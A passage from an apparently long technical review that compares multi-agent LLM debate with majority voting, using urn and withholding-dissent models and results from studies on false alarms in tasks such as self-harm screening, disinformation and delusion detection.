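The right answer comes up more often, but a wrong answer moves the share further when it does come up (5.5 points down, against 3.6 up), and the two effects cancel exactly. The same holds for any panel size. If the urn holds $S$ balls, a share $p$ of them white, and $n$ members each draw one and put it back, then on average $np$ of the $n$ added balls are white. The expected share after the round is

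$$\frac{pS + pn}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Here, the quantity is a member's chance of being right. A member that wrongly flags an item 40% of the time before discussion still does so 40% of the time, on average, after any number of rounds. A single discussion can move its chance of being right far from 60% in either direction, but the gains and losses balance over many items.

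The theorem concerns one member's belief, and a vote taken after discussion can come out slightly differently. When three members draw from the original urn, their majority is right 64.8% of the time in the blind round and 64.6% after one round of discussion. The vote gets slightly worse because the members have all read the same answers, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them and their errors become more correlated. On items where each member is right only 40% of the time, the effect reverses and the vote improves from 35.2% to 35.4%. Either way, the panel runs another round and gets practically the same result.

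The result depends on members having the same starting beliefs and reading every answer. Each answer must also count equally, however good the reason behind it, and only the answers may change a member's belief. The proof still works if the first condition is relaxed slightly, so that a member's belief only has to equal the average belief of the members whose answers it reads. This covers a member who sees only its own previous answer, so the model predicts that a second look is also neutral.

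Experts on a panel should start with different beliefs. Each member's belief can then move towards the others', but the panel's average doesn't change if everyone reads everyone else and all hold their beliefs with the same total weight. Differences of opinion alone therefore don't produce an improvement.

### How well neutrality describes real debates

*Debate or Vote* tested the theory with five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in per cent correct. The last two columns show the average member's accuracy over five rounds, which should stay level if discussion is neutral.

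| Questions | Vote without discussion | Vote after two rounds | Average member, round 1 | Average member, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 49.4 |
| School mathematics | 94.0 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 49.4 | 40.5 |
| Completing a description | 80.3 | 80.3 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| Common sense | 83.0 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
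| Choosing the better of two responses | 48.7 | 49.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 |

Averaged over all seven sets, the plain vote scored 76.9% and the vote after discussion 73.8%. The whole gap came from the two sets of calculations; on the other five, discussion matched the plain vote or beat it by up to 2.7 points. With another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the plain vote scored higher on five of the seven. With GPT-4 and a larger Qwen model, the difference after two rounds was at most one point.

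*Debate or Vote* describes accuracy as essentially flat from round to round. That is fair for four of the seven sets, but accuracy fell by almost nine points on formal logic and by more than four on both kinds of calculation. The series may also miss the largest change, since a single copy working alone got 81.4% of the arithmetic right, compared with 54.0% in the first listed round. A more direct test repeated the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same starting point, and average accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points per round. Neutrality looks like a reasonable approximation for questions of knowledge and judgement, but for calculation it overstates how well discussion does, at least with this small model.

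The scoring method can also change whether debate or the vote scores higher. On school mathematics, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% when final answers were extracted from the text using Du and colleagues' method. When members had to write their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore reflect how answers were extracted.

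Discussion among expert personas did slightly better than a vote in one of two tests. A panel that included doctor and psychologist personas answered 84.2% of 272 medical questions correctly after two rounds of discussion, compared with 82.4% by vote, a difference of five questions. On school mathematics, a panel of personas scored 13 points lower after discussion than in its blind vote.

Another experiment measured how much discussion could gain if members kept their right answers. The program checked each answer against the key and froze a member's answer once it was right. After five rounds, average accuracy over the seven sets rose from about 71% to 83%. Some of that gain comes from repeated guessing, but it also shows that members often reach right answers during a discussion and then abandon them. Without an answer key, the program can only freeze answers that match the previous round's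 majority. This brought the two-round average to 76.3%, just short of the plain vote.

### What tips the balance towards the right answer

In the urn, every answer adds one ball. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let confident answers add more. Suppose one member draws from the original urn, where 60% of the balls are white, and adds 0.9 of a ball if the answer is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, matching the confidence of each answer. The share of white balls becomes 6.9/10.9 with probability 0.6 and 6/10.5 with probability 0.4, which averages 60.8%. If the two confidence levels are swapped, the average is 59.2%. Zhu and colleagues prove that when confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, the expected belief in the right label never falls from one round to the next and sometimes rises.

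Language models don't automatically meet this condition. On hard questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean that confidence carries no information. Llama 3.1 8B did so 64% of the time. Zhu and colleagues raised both figures to about 75% with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They then trained the models to use each other's stated confidence in debate. Models that also learned to use confidence beat those trained only to pick the best answer from a discussion in 15 of 16 comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. Their advantage over a plain vote was under one point for both models on MMLU, a broad exam. On GPQA, which contains hard science questions, it was 1.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other.

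Zhu and colleagues also tried starting debates from more varied answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept five, choosing as many different ones as possible. The share of questions on which at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. This improves the starting answers but leaves the later rounds as neutral as before. It would probably help less with a yes-or-no label, because the method would include a dissenting answer whenever one of the ten runs produced one, whether or not it was right. That helps on items that most runs get wrong and hurts on items that most get right.

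Confidence is a crude substitute for what discussion is supposed to provide, which is reasons that a colleague can check. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this to the same model. After reading the discussion, a member adds $w$ balls for each of the $n$ answers and then $m$ more for its own critique of them. If the critique adds $b$ white balls on average, its advantage over the member's present belief is $\delta = b - mp$, and the expected belief after the round is

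$$p + \frac{\delta}{S + m + wn}.$$

In the earlier urn with 6 white and 4 black balls, suppose three answers are worth one ball each and a critique is worth two. If 75% of the critique's balls are white on average, then $\delta = 1.5 - 1.2 = 0.3$, and the expected belief in the right label rises from 60% to 62%. If the critique's average only matches the member's existing belief of 60%, $\delta$ is zero and the expected belief doesn't change. If the average is lower than 60%, the expected belief falls.

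A member can critique its own answer without colleagues. In Hao and colleagues' test, a second look alone raised accuracy, although the neutral model predicts no change. Discussion therefore has to improve a member's critique more than rereading the item would, as the coder's reason did in the invented diabetes note example.

Even with a steady advantage, the gains shrink because each round adds balls to the urn and makes its composition harder to shift. With $\delta$ fixed at 0.3, the expected belief rises from 62% to 63.5% in the second round and to 64.7% in the third. Meanwhile, members read more of the same material, so their errors become more correlated and the final vote pools fewer effective votes. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why debates often improve early, peak and then decline.

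Their remedy is to train models to critique answers. They showed a model pairs of its own answers to mathematics problems, often conflicting ones, and rewarded it for settling on the right answer. The trained models did better both in debate and alone. However, this training requires problems with checkable answers, which borderline items often don't have.

Hu and colleagues come to a more optimistic conclusion, that debate amplifies correct answers. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set out the argument and reconcile it with the neutral urn. It assumes that behind each response lies a concept, roughly a way of understanding the question, and that members treat each other's responses as evidence about which concept is true. If $h$ is a concept, $x$ the item and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the responses, a member gives $h$ a weight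 proportional to

$$P(h)\,P(x \mid h)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid h).$$

Suppose the choice is between the true rule, "the note must record a diagnosis", and a false one, "symptoms are enough". After reading the note, a member gives the true rule a probability of 40%. The member then hears an argument from a coder that is nine times as likely under the true rule as under the false one, and arguments from two physicians that are each 1.5 times as likely under the false rule. The odds in favour of the true rule become $(0.4/0.6) \times 9/(1.5 \times 1.5) = 2.67$, a probability of 73%. The coder's strong argument outweighs the physicians' two weak ones, which cannot happen in an urn where every answer adds one ball. If the coder's argument had been only twice as likely under the true rule, the probability would have fallen to 37%.

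Hu and colleagues prove that if at least one response clearly fits the true concept, the panel will on average be more accurate in the next round than if no such response existed. This compares a panel that has a good response with one that lacks it, so it does not show that discussion makes a given panel more accurate. They also prove that debate can beat the blind vote, but only under further conditions. Their formula multiplies the responses together as if they were independent evidence, so when two members share a base model and make the same mistake, that mistake counts twice. A persuasive argument for the false rule would also gain weight in the same way as a good argument for the true one.

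Yoa and colleagues conclude that discussion justifies the extra computation only on some items, and they built a system that tries to identify them. A lead model answers alone and consults another agent only if the probabilities it assigned to its own words indicate low confidence. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of 500 mathematics problems, this system scored 87.2% and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and an ordinary debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. But if the lead model raised a false alarm with full confidence, no other agent would review it.

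### When members keep their disagreement to themselves

The models so far assume that members state the label they believe is correct. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. They give each member a private label and a stated label, which may differ. Their model has only two labels, such as "flag" and "don't flag". The list below gives the model's symbols and their values in a worked example. Here $r$ and $\rho$ no longer stand for recall and the correlation between errors.

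| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | Withholding: the chance that a member who privately disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's label | 0.3 or 0.7 |
| $a$ | Internalization: the chance that a member who withholds also adopts the majority's label privately | 0.5 |
| $\rho$ | Reconsideration: the chance that a member who states its own label rethinks it when everyone it sees disagrees | 1 |
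| $r$ | The chance that rethinking ends on the right label | 0.8 |
| $\gamma$ | Net correction, $\rho(2r-1)$ | 0.6 |

If only some of the visible labels disagree with a member's own, its chance of rethinking falls in proportion.

The hardest case for a panel, and the one where a vote is sure to fail, is a large group in which almost everyone is wrong and a small share $Z$ is privately right. Each right member sees a wrong majority. With probability $c$ it withholds, and it then keeps its private label with probability $1-a$. With probability $1-c$ it speaks and sees that everyone disagrees, and it stays right unless it rethinks and ends up wrong, which happens with probability $\rho(1-r)$. The share of the original minority that is still right after the round is therefore

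$$c(1-a) + (1-c)\,[1 - \rho(1-r)].$$

The members who spoke also win converts. They make up a share $(1-c)Z$ of all statements, so each wrong member rethinks with probability $\rho(1-c)Z$ and ends up right with probability $r$. This adds $(1-c)\rho r$ for every member of the original minority. Adding the two parts gives the factor by which the minority grows:

$$c(1-a) + (1-c)\,[1 - \rho(1-r) + \rho r] = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

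The minority grows if this factor exceeds 1, which means that $(1-c)\gamma$, the correction by members who speak, must exceed $ca$, the loss of members who give in. Solving for $c$ gives the highest rate of withholding at which the panel can still recover:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

With the example values, $c^* = 0.6/1.1$, or about 0.55. The next table shows one round on either side of that threshold for a group of 1,000 in which 10 members start out right.

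| | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right members at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Withhold and adopt the majority's label | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Speak, rethink and end up wrong | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Wrong members they win over | +5.6 | +2.4 |
| Right members after the round | 12.7 | 8.3 |

The minority grows by a factor of 1.27 in the first case and shrinks to 0.83 of its size in the second. These factors assume that members respond to a statement in the round it is made. The full equations delay responses by one round, which changes the factors to about 1.18 and 0.87 but leaves the threshold the same.

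In this model, withholding does lasting damage only if members also come to believe what they said. As $a$ approaches zero, $c^*$ approaches 1, because a member who is only being polite still has the right label to offer later. If $\gamma$ is positive, a panel that starts out unanimously right stays right at any level of withholding, so conformity does harm only by preventing recovery from a wrong majority. As in a plain vote, a correct minority does worst when there are only two labels. With several labels, the panel can recover at higher rates of withholding.

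The derivation assumes a large group in which each member sees at least three others. In a panel of three or five, one member's random choice can decide the outcome, so the threshold describes a tendency over many items.

### What happened when language models played the game

Mansuri and colleagues tested the theory on nine language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five copies of a model formed a hiring panel and had to choose the candidate with more positive findings. A briefing that everyone read favoured the weaker candidate by three findings to one. Each member also had private notes, which put the stronger candidate ahead for informed members but left the weaker one ahead for the others. Each panel had zero to three informed members, so the blind vote was wrong by design in most panels. In each of three rounds, members stated a choice and could reveal one private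 finding. Members also gave their private choice in answer to a separate question that the others never saw.

Members withheld least often when told that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement, more often when given no instruction on the subject, and most often when warned that open disagreement was harmful. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the gain from discussion over the blind vote shrank as withholding rose further above the panel's own threshold, as the formula predicts.

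Models that reason at length before answering withheld less, but their thresholds were so low that their withholding still exceeded them even when they were instructed to be honest. When these models stated the majority's choice, they usually switched to it privately too. Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and set it to the minimum in a sixth. Net correction and the gain from discussion increased in all six, though withholding did not change consistently. These results don't justify switching reasoning off in general, because the task fixed in advance how many members would start out right. On ordinary items, a member that reasons less may also make more errors in the blind round.

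The reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold the rest. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, although it used that evidence less well.

Mansuri and colleagues also ran an experiment, with predictions recorded beforehand, in which they directly controlled whether four models withheld their private choices. When a program replaced every stated choice with the visible majority's, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When the program published every member's private choice instead, only GPT-4o-mini improved, because the other three models were already stating their private choices. An instruction to speak up may therefore achieve little with newer models, because there may be no hidden disagreement to reveal.

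The pattern also appeared on two of three other tests. In one, a set of puzzles, each private clue ruled out one option. In the other, a set of medical cases, the shared description pointed to the wrong diagnosis and only some members had the finding that corrected it. The third test used questions whose answers were spread over several documents. Net correction there was negative for every model, so recovery was impossible under the formula. Panels still gained a little, partly because wrong answers split among many alternatives and partly because evidence stayed visible once a member had revealed it.

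The experiments support the ordering that the formula predicts better than they support the mechanism behind it. The model assumes that rethinking always increases in proportion to disagreement, but when Mansuri and colleagues shuffled the records of who had faced how much disagreement, they found this pattern in only a minority of settings. They therefore treat $\gamma$ as a measure of which way labels moved and do not claim that disagreement moved them. The model also underestimates how often panels recover from a wrong majority, because it does not account for new evidence. Some of what it counts as withholding looks like sensible updating, because the revealed findings in the reasoning models usually favoured the majority at the time.

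These results also apply only partly to panels of simulated experts, because the members usually all read the same item and so have no evidence that is hidden from the others. A member can still point out a detail that the others overlooked. Panels that give each member a different document are more like the hiring task and should gain more from discussion.

### When rethinking leads the wrong way

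In the formula, a bias that members share would probably lower $r$, though this is an inference, because Mansuri and colleagues' model has no variable for bias. In the hiring task, rethinking almost always led to the right candidate, because members only had to count findings. On a borderline item, members who all misread the rule in the same way may repeat the mistake when they rethink.

If $r$ is exactly one half, then $\gamma$ is zero and a fully open panel keeps its right minority at the same size on average, like the neutral urn. Below one half, $\gamma$ is negative and the growth factor is less than 1 at every level of withholding, so a right minority shrinks on average however open the panel is. With $r = 0.4$ and the other example values unchanged, $\gamma$ is −0.2, and the right minority shrinks by a fifth each round if members always say what they think, or by 29% if $c = 0.3$.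 Openness can also harm a panel that starts out almost unanimously right. Such a panel is safe only if $c$ exceeds $|\gamma|/(|\gamma|+a)$, here about 0.29. Below that, the few wrong members win over the rest.

A bias towards flagging helps on true cases and hurts on negative items, which don't deserve the flag. Suppose members who rethink end up at "flag" 60% of the time, whatever the item. Then $r$ is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is +0.2 on true cases, while $r$ is 0.4 and $\gamma$ is −0.2 on negative items. If members withhold less than about 29% of the time, a lone member who flags tends to win over the panel in both cases, so discussion both recovers missed cases and creates false alarms. A single $\gamma$ for all items could be close to zero and hide both effects. Anyone with labelled items can check for this by estimating $\gamma$ separately for true cases and negative items, as the rate at which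 wrong members switch to the right label when everyone they see disagrees, minus the rate at which right members switch to the wrong one.

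## On real classification tasks, does discussion reduce false positives?

Few researchers have separated true cases from negative items in this way, and fewer have compared discussion with a vote on a realistic labelling task. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect discussion to remove more false alarms than a vote. The clearest reductions come from systems whose members never talk to each other, or from comparisons with a single pass, which can't separate the effect of discussion from that of voting. Only one experiment lets us count the false alarms left by each method. On its 122 diaries, the debate left one fewer false alarm than the vote but missed five more true cases.

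### Systems whose members never talk to each other

In self-harm screening, a false alarm takes up a clinician's time, and a missed case can leave someone in danger without help. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a three-member system on 161 chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm. The system had a false-positive rate of 9.5%, compared with 15.9% for a single pass, and missed cases at the same rate.

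The members are simulated experts (a frontline worker, a risk specialist and a legal reviewer), but each reads only the original item and none sees another's label or reasons. The system therefore uses repeated sampling with an option to abstain, and it provides no evidence about discussion. The program repeatedly asks the worker whether the item is safe, unsafe or in need of escalation, and drops a label once it clearly trails the leading one. If "escalate" wins, or no label wins within 100 calls, the item goes to the risk specialist, then to the legal reviewer and finally to a human.

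The reduction is also uncertain because the percentages correspond to very few items. The table leaves out items that the system passed to a human.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 7 of 44 (15.9%) | 32 of 113 |
| Three members, one call each | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 33 of 114 |
| Three members, vote of five calls each | 7 of 44 (15.9%) | 32 of 114 |
| Three members, up to 100 calls each | 4 of 42 (9.5%) | 32 of 113 |

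The full system produced only three fewer false alarms than the single pass. It also sent two more safe items to a human, so it may have cleared only one of the three and passed on the other two. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (7.9% to 29.4% for the single pass, 3.7% to 22.1% for the full system). One call per member did better than the single pass, but a vote of five calls per member did not, which looks more like chance than an effect of sampling.

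In a second test on 250 Reddit posts, the full system used about 80 calls per item and raised 45 false alarms on 198 safe posts, compared with 47 for the single pass. Karnam and Joshi acknowledge that a vote of three calls achieves similar accuracy with far fewer calls. The number of missed cases stayed constant, which they attribute mainly to wrong labels in the test data, such as appropriate chatbot refusals that annotators had marked unsafe.

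*Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) describes a system built at Google to find mislabelled data. Its members, too, vote without discussion, and all of them ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The test used 1,000 product listings from an online shop, half of them in the wrong category. A false alarm here is a correctly categorised listing that the system flags as wrong.

| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
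|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 66% | 38% | 20% |
| Council of three | 85% | 45% | 8% |
| Council of three with category graph | 100% | 98% | 0% |

The test behind the near-perfect last row was unfair because the algorithm used the true category. It used the graph to measure how far the category under review was from the true one in the shop's catalogue. For 485 of the 500 wrong categories that distance was above zero, which revealed the error to the system. In ordinary use nobody knows the true category in advance. You and Paul describe the experiment as a test of the system's upper bound.

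In the second row, false alarms fall and recall rises, but voting may not be the cause. The votes of the three members, a policy expert, a data analyst and a pattern detector, carry weights of 1, 2 and 0.5, and the system flags a listing when the total reaches 2. The data analyst can reach that total alone, while the other two together reach only 1.5, so the council's decision is always the data analyst's. If You and Paul kept the same weights when they removed the graph, the improvement came from the data analyst's instructions alone.

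Instructions mattered in this system. With neutral instructions, precision and recall were both zero, because the members tended to accept whatever category a listing already had. Then You and Paul told the members to be sceptical and to look actively for mismatches.

### Discussion compared with a single pass

Other systems do let their members discuss their answers. In *Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats*, Kula and Tamajka (2026) had a leader put each question to three annotators. The annotators had identical instructions but ran on different open-weight models, so the setup tests mixed base models, not expert roles. If their answers differed, the leader ran a debate of up to 20 rounds. The annotators could read the whole discussion and change their labels. If they still disagreed, the leader decided.

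| Task | Arrangement | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims worth fact-checking, 318 English texts | Panel | 25% | 89% |
| | Llama-3.1-405B alone | 40% | 94% |
| | GPT-4o mini alone | 24% | 84% |
| Disinformation, 152 Polish texts | Panel | 17% | 98% |
| | GPT-5.2 alone | About 5% | 84% |
| Verifiable factual claims, 329 Bulgarian texts | Panel | 18% | 76% |
| | Llama-3.1-405B alone | 21% | 75% |
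| | GPT-5.2 alone | 49% | 98% |

(The 5% for GPT-5.2 follows from its accuracy and recall.)

The English task shows the largest reduction. The panel raised about 53 false alarms, compared with 84 for Llama alone, but found five or six fewer true cases. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, had about the same false-positive rate as the panel on its own, though its recall was five points lower. On the Bulgarian task, Llama-3.1-405B was both the leader and one of the annotators, so the comparison with Llama alone is more informative. The panel did slightly better on both measures there, with about six fewer false alarms and one or two more true cases.

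The single models differed from each other far more than the panel differed from Llama. GPT-5.2 was much less likely than the panel to flag the Polish texts and much more likely to flag the Bulgarian ones. It was also more accurate overall on the Polish task, at 91% against 88%, but it missed about eight of the 49 disinformation texts, while the panel missed one. If false alarms are the main problem, trying another model might therefore help more than adding a debate.

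Kula and Tamajka don't report a vote on the annotators' first answers, so the benefit of discussion is unknown. Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, described earlier, did at least as well with a plain vote as with discussion, and the same could be true here.

*Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) describes VulTrial, a system that uses opposing roles to hold a mock trial over code. A "security researcher" lists possible vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), and the "code author" refutes or accepts each one. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board rules on each alleged flaw.

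The test set, PrimeVul, is well suited to measuring false positives because it pairs vulnerable functions with nearly identical harmless ones. Its strictest measure counts a pair only if the system labels both functions correctly, so a system that flags everything scores zero. In earlier tests on PrimeVul, GPT-4 working alone got both right in 12.4% of pairs. With GPT-4o as the base model, VulTrial improved on a single agent by 102% and on an earlier system with one auditor and one critic by 84%. Doubling a score like GPT-4's would still leave about three quarters of the pairs wrong.

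Part of this gain may come from the rule for the final label. VulTrial flags a function only if the review board calls at least one flaw valid, rates it as highly severe and recommends fixing it immediately. Widyasari and colleagues chose this strict threshold to reduce false positives. A model could rate its own findings in a single pass and apply the same threshold, which would be a fairer baseline. The baselines did not include a vote. Removing any of the four roles lowered the score, so the defence and the review board seem to help. However, additional rounds of argument brought no improvement with GPT-4o. If the code author's first reply contains the useful objections, a single round of criticism may be enough.

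Two medical systems are also often described as panels, though diagnosis has no simple false-positive rate because it is a choice among many diseases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, in which a single model plays five doctors who debate what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. The paper uses 304 difficult published cases to compare the orchestrator with the same model, OpenAI's o3, working alone.

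| Arrangement | Correct diagnoses | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 as a panel, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the cheaper setting, the panel got only about four more cases right, so its main benefit was a 70% saving. One of the five doctors is assigned to veto expensive tests that would reveal little, whereas the instructions for o3 alone didn't mention cost. In the most accurate setting, the gain was a substantial seven points. But the orchestrator also uses cost estimates and combines several model responses, so we can't tell from the comparison with o3 alone whether debate among the roles produced the gain.

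*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024) reports a much larger improvement. GPT-4 Turbo played a team of junior and senior doctors, who worked through 16 cases five times each. The first diagnosis was wrong all 80 times, but after discussion the team was right 61 times.

The design made a large improvement almost inevitable. The researchers chose cases that real doctors had misdiagnosed because of cognitive biases, and they instructed the member who spoke first to make swift assumptions. The first score counted one diagnosis, while the second gave credit if either of the team's top two was correct. Since no case started with a right answer, discussion could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The study shows that GPT-4 Turbo could recover from a bad first guess. It is unclear whether it needed simulated colleagues to do so, because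 the researchers did not compare discussion with a second attempt by one model or a vote among several.

### Discussion compared with a vote

The best evidence for discussion comes from Tseng and colleagues, who compared it with a vote on the same three models' first answers. They tested three line-ups of models on 200 items from each of five expert-labelled datasets. Discussion consistently beat the vote, and accuracy rose from round to round.

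Rethinking alone probably doesn't explain this. When GPT-4o reviewed and revised its own labels, its average accuracy fell by 1.4 points compared with a single pass, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by 0.3. A vote among five samples from one model raised accuracy by only 0.7 points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for Gemini. The control isn't perfect, because each model reviewed its answers to all items, whereas Hao and colleagues' second look, which did as well as discussion, covered only the disputed questions.

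Tseng and colleagues' result is a good reason to try discussion on expert labelling tasks, but they measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether discussion would reduce false positives.

*Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. The study used transcripts of spoken diaries by people who had at least moderate persecutory ideas, such as a belief that others intend to harm them. The models had to decide whether each diary contained delusional content and, if so, what type. Two clinical psychologists labelled the diaries, and a third expert settled their disagreements.

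Chen and colleagues combined the labels of three large open-weight models, GLM-4.6, GPT-OSS and Qwen-3, in three ways. The first was a majority vote. In the second, Qwen-3 acted as a judge and read the labels and reasoning of the other two whenever they disagreed about the type. In the third, the other two debated their disagreement for up to two turns, then Qwen-3 read the debate and decided. The debaters had no distinct expert roles, and each could defend its label, concede or propose a combination.

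The study is unusually informative because its second and third methods are almost identical except for the exchange between the two annotators. Both use the same base models, original reasons and final judge.

Chen and colleagues report F1 scores rather than false positives, but they also report how many diaries each model flagged as containing delusional content. Together, these figures fit only one set of error counts. According to the human labels, 63 of the 122 diaries contained delusional content and the other 59 did not.

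| Arrangement | False alarms | Missed cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 alone | 13 | 6 | 0.857 |
| GPT-OSS alone | 17 | 1 | 0.873 |
| Qwen-3 alone | 9 | 11 | 0.839 |
| Vote among all three | 12 | 5 | 0.872 |
| Qwen-3 judges without a debate | 13 | 5 | 0.866 |
| Qwen-3 judges after a debate | 11 | 10 | 0.835 |

The debate slightly reduced the false-positive rate, from 20.3% with the vote to 18.6%. But recall fell from 92% to 84%, and precision stayed at 83%, because the panel flagged fewer diaries without getting better at telling the two kinds apart. Compared with the judge who saw no debate, the debate removed two false positives and doubled the number of missed cases.

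All of these differences arose on the 31 diaries where GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS disagreed about the type. On those diaries, the debate scored an F1 of 0.667, below each of the three models working alone (0.769 to 0.833). Qwen-3 scored 0.821 when it read only the diary, 0.800 when it also read the other models' reasoning, and 0.667 when it read their debate as well. With so few diaries, the size of the drop is uncertain, and the difference between 0.821 and 0.800 could easily be chance.

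Chen and colleagues give an example of a debate that overturned a correct label. A speaker felt that people "research me online" to find things to use against them, but recognised that such thoughts were irrational. The psychologists labelled this as persecutory, and so did GPT-OSS. GLM-4.6 argued that it was not a delusion, because a person who doubts a belief doesn't hold it with fixed conviction. GPT-OSS agreed in its first reply and formally conceded in its second. Qwen-3 then confirmed that there was nothing to flag.

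GLM-4.6's argument is not absurd, and the human experts found these diaries difficult too. Before the third expert joined, the two psychologists agreed on the presence of delusional content in only 62% of diaries. This difficulty may partly explain why debate did worse here than in Tseng and colleagues' study. The format may also matter. In that study, all three members discussed and then voted, so one member's concession did not necessarily decide the outcome. With two debaters, a concession leaves nobody to defend the other label.

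The debate could not have removed most of the false alarms, because they were on diaries that the models never debated. GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS agreed from the start on the other 91 diaries, which contained nine or ten of the 11 false alarms that remained at the end. Most of the simulated tutoring experts' errors were also on items that the panel never discussed.

### Reducing false alarms with better instructions

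Chen and colleagues also tested how much a single pass improves with better instructions. They started with only the names of the types of delusion, then added definitions, then rules for when not to use a label, and finally short examples. The table gives precision for identifying the type of delusion, with recall in brackets.

| Instructions | GLM-4.6 | GPT-OSS | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 59% (89%) | 53% (85%) | 60% (75%) |
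| With definitions | 58% (89%) | 58% (89%) | 60% (80%) |
| With exclusion rules | 57% (81%) | 61% (86%) | 73% (80%) |
| With examples | 73% (84%) | 67% (88%) | 75% (73%) |

The full instructions raised precision by about 14 or 15 points in all three models. Recall fell by five points in GLM-4.6 and three in Qwen-3, and rose by three in GPT-OSS. This is a much better trade-off between precision and recall than the debate produced, and it required no additional model calls.

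The exclusion rules, which Chen and colleagues emphasise, clearly raised precision on their own only in Qwen-3, where they added 14 points without any loss of recall. In GLM-4.6, precision rose only after the examples were added, and in GPT-OSS the examples raised it more than the rules did. But when the models labelled speakers' emotions, the full instructions lowered F1 in all three, most of all in GLM-4.6, from 0.797 to 0.694. Speakers often imply an emotion without naming it, so strict rules may have led the models away from what human readers would infer.

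The council in You and Paul's study and the mock trial in Widyasari and colleagues' study both gave their members more specific instructions than a simple request for a label. A single pass with equally careful instructions might therefore have achieved part of the same reduction in false alarms.

### Whether discussion improves the reasons

Reviewers of flagged items often rely on the panel's explanation, so a correct flag with invented reasons can still mislead them. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, measured both the answers and the reasons. They count a statement as a hallucination if it contradicts the patient's records, medical knowledge or another statement in the same explanation, or if medical knowledge doesn't support it.

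The study tested four models of very different strength, from GPT-5.4-mini to the small Llama-3.2-3B, on three medical tasks with 200 items each. Each model worked alone and in three kinds of group, with every member of a group using the same base model. In the first, three specialists answered separately and a moderator kept only conclusions that at least two of them supported. In the second, three members debated for two rounds before another copy of the model decided. In the third, three members answered, three more revised those answers, and a final copy decided.

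In one task that closely resembles the flagging problem, models had to find statements in a summary of a hospital stay that the record of the stay did not support. GPT-5.4-mini scored an F1 of 0.415 alone and 0.497 in its best group. This is a clear improvement on a hard task, but it could have come from fewer false alarms or fewer missed errors, since F1 counts both. Across all tasks, groups beat the single model in 23 of 36 comparisons.

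The explanations did not improve in the same way. Hallucination showed a statistically clear change in only 12 of the 36 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. On medical exam questions, the share of hallucinated statements changed as follows.

| Base model | Alone | Separate specialists with a moderator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
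| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | 13.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7% | 32.6% | 35.1% |

In both models, debate produced slightly more hallucination than using specialists without discussion. Increasing the group size from three to seven made almost no difference.

Replacing only the final decision-maker had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.4-mini made the final decision in a group of Llama models, the share of statements that contradicted medical knowledge fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the six Llama members contributed nothing measurable to the accuracy of the reasons. A designer who has access to one strong model might do just as well to have it label the items alone.

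Jang and colleagues did not compare the groups with a vote among independent answers, and the groups made several times as many calls as the single model. The improvement in F1 may therefore come from the additional computation.

### Equal budgets for thinking

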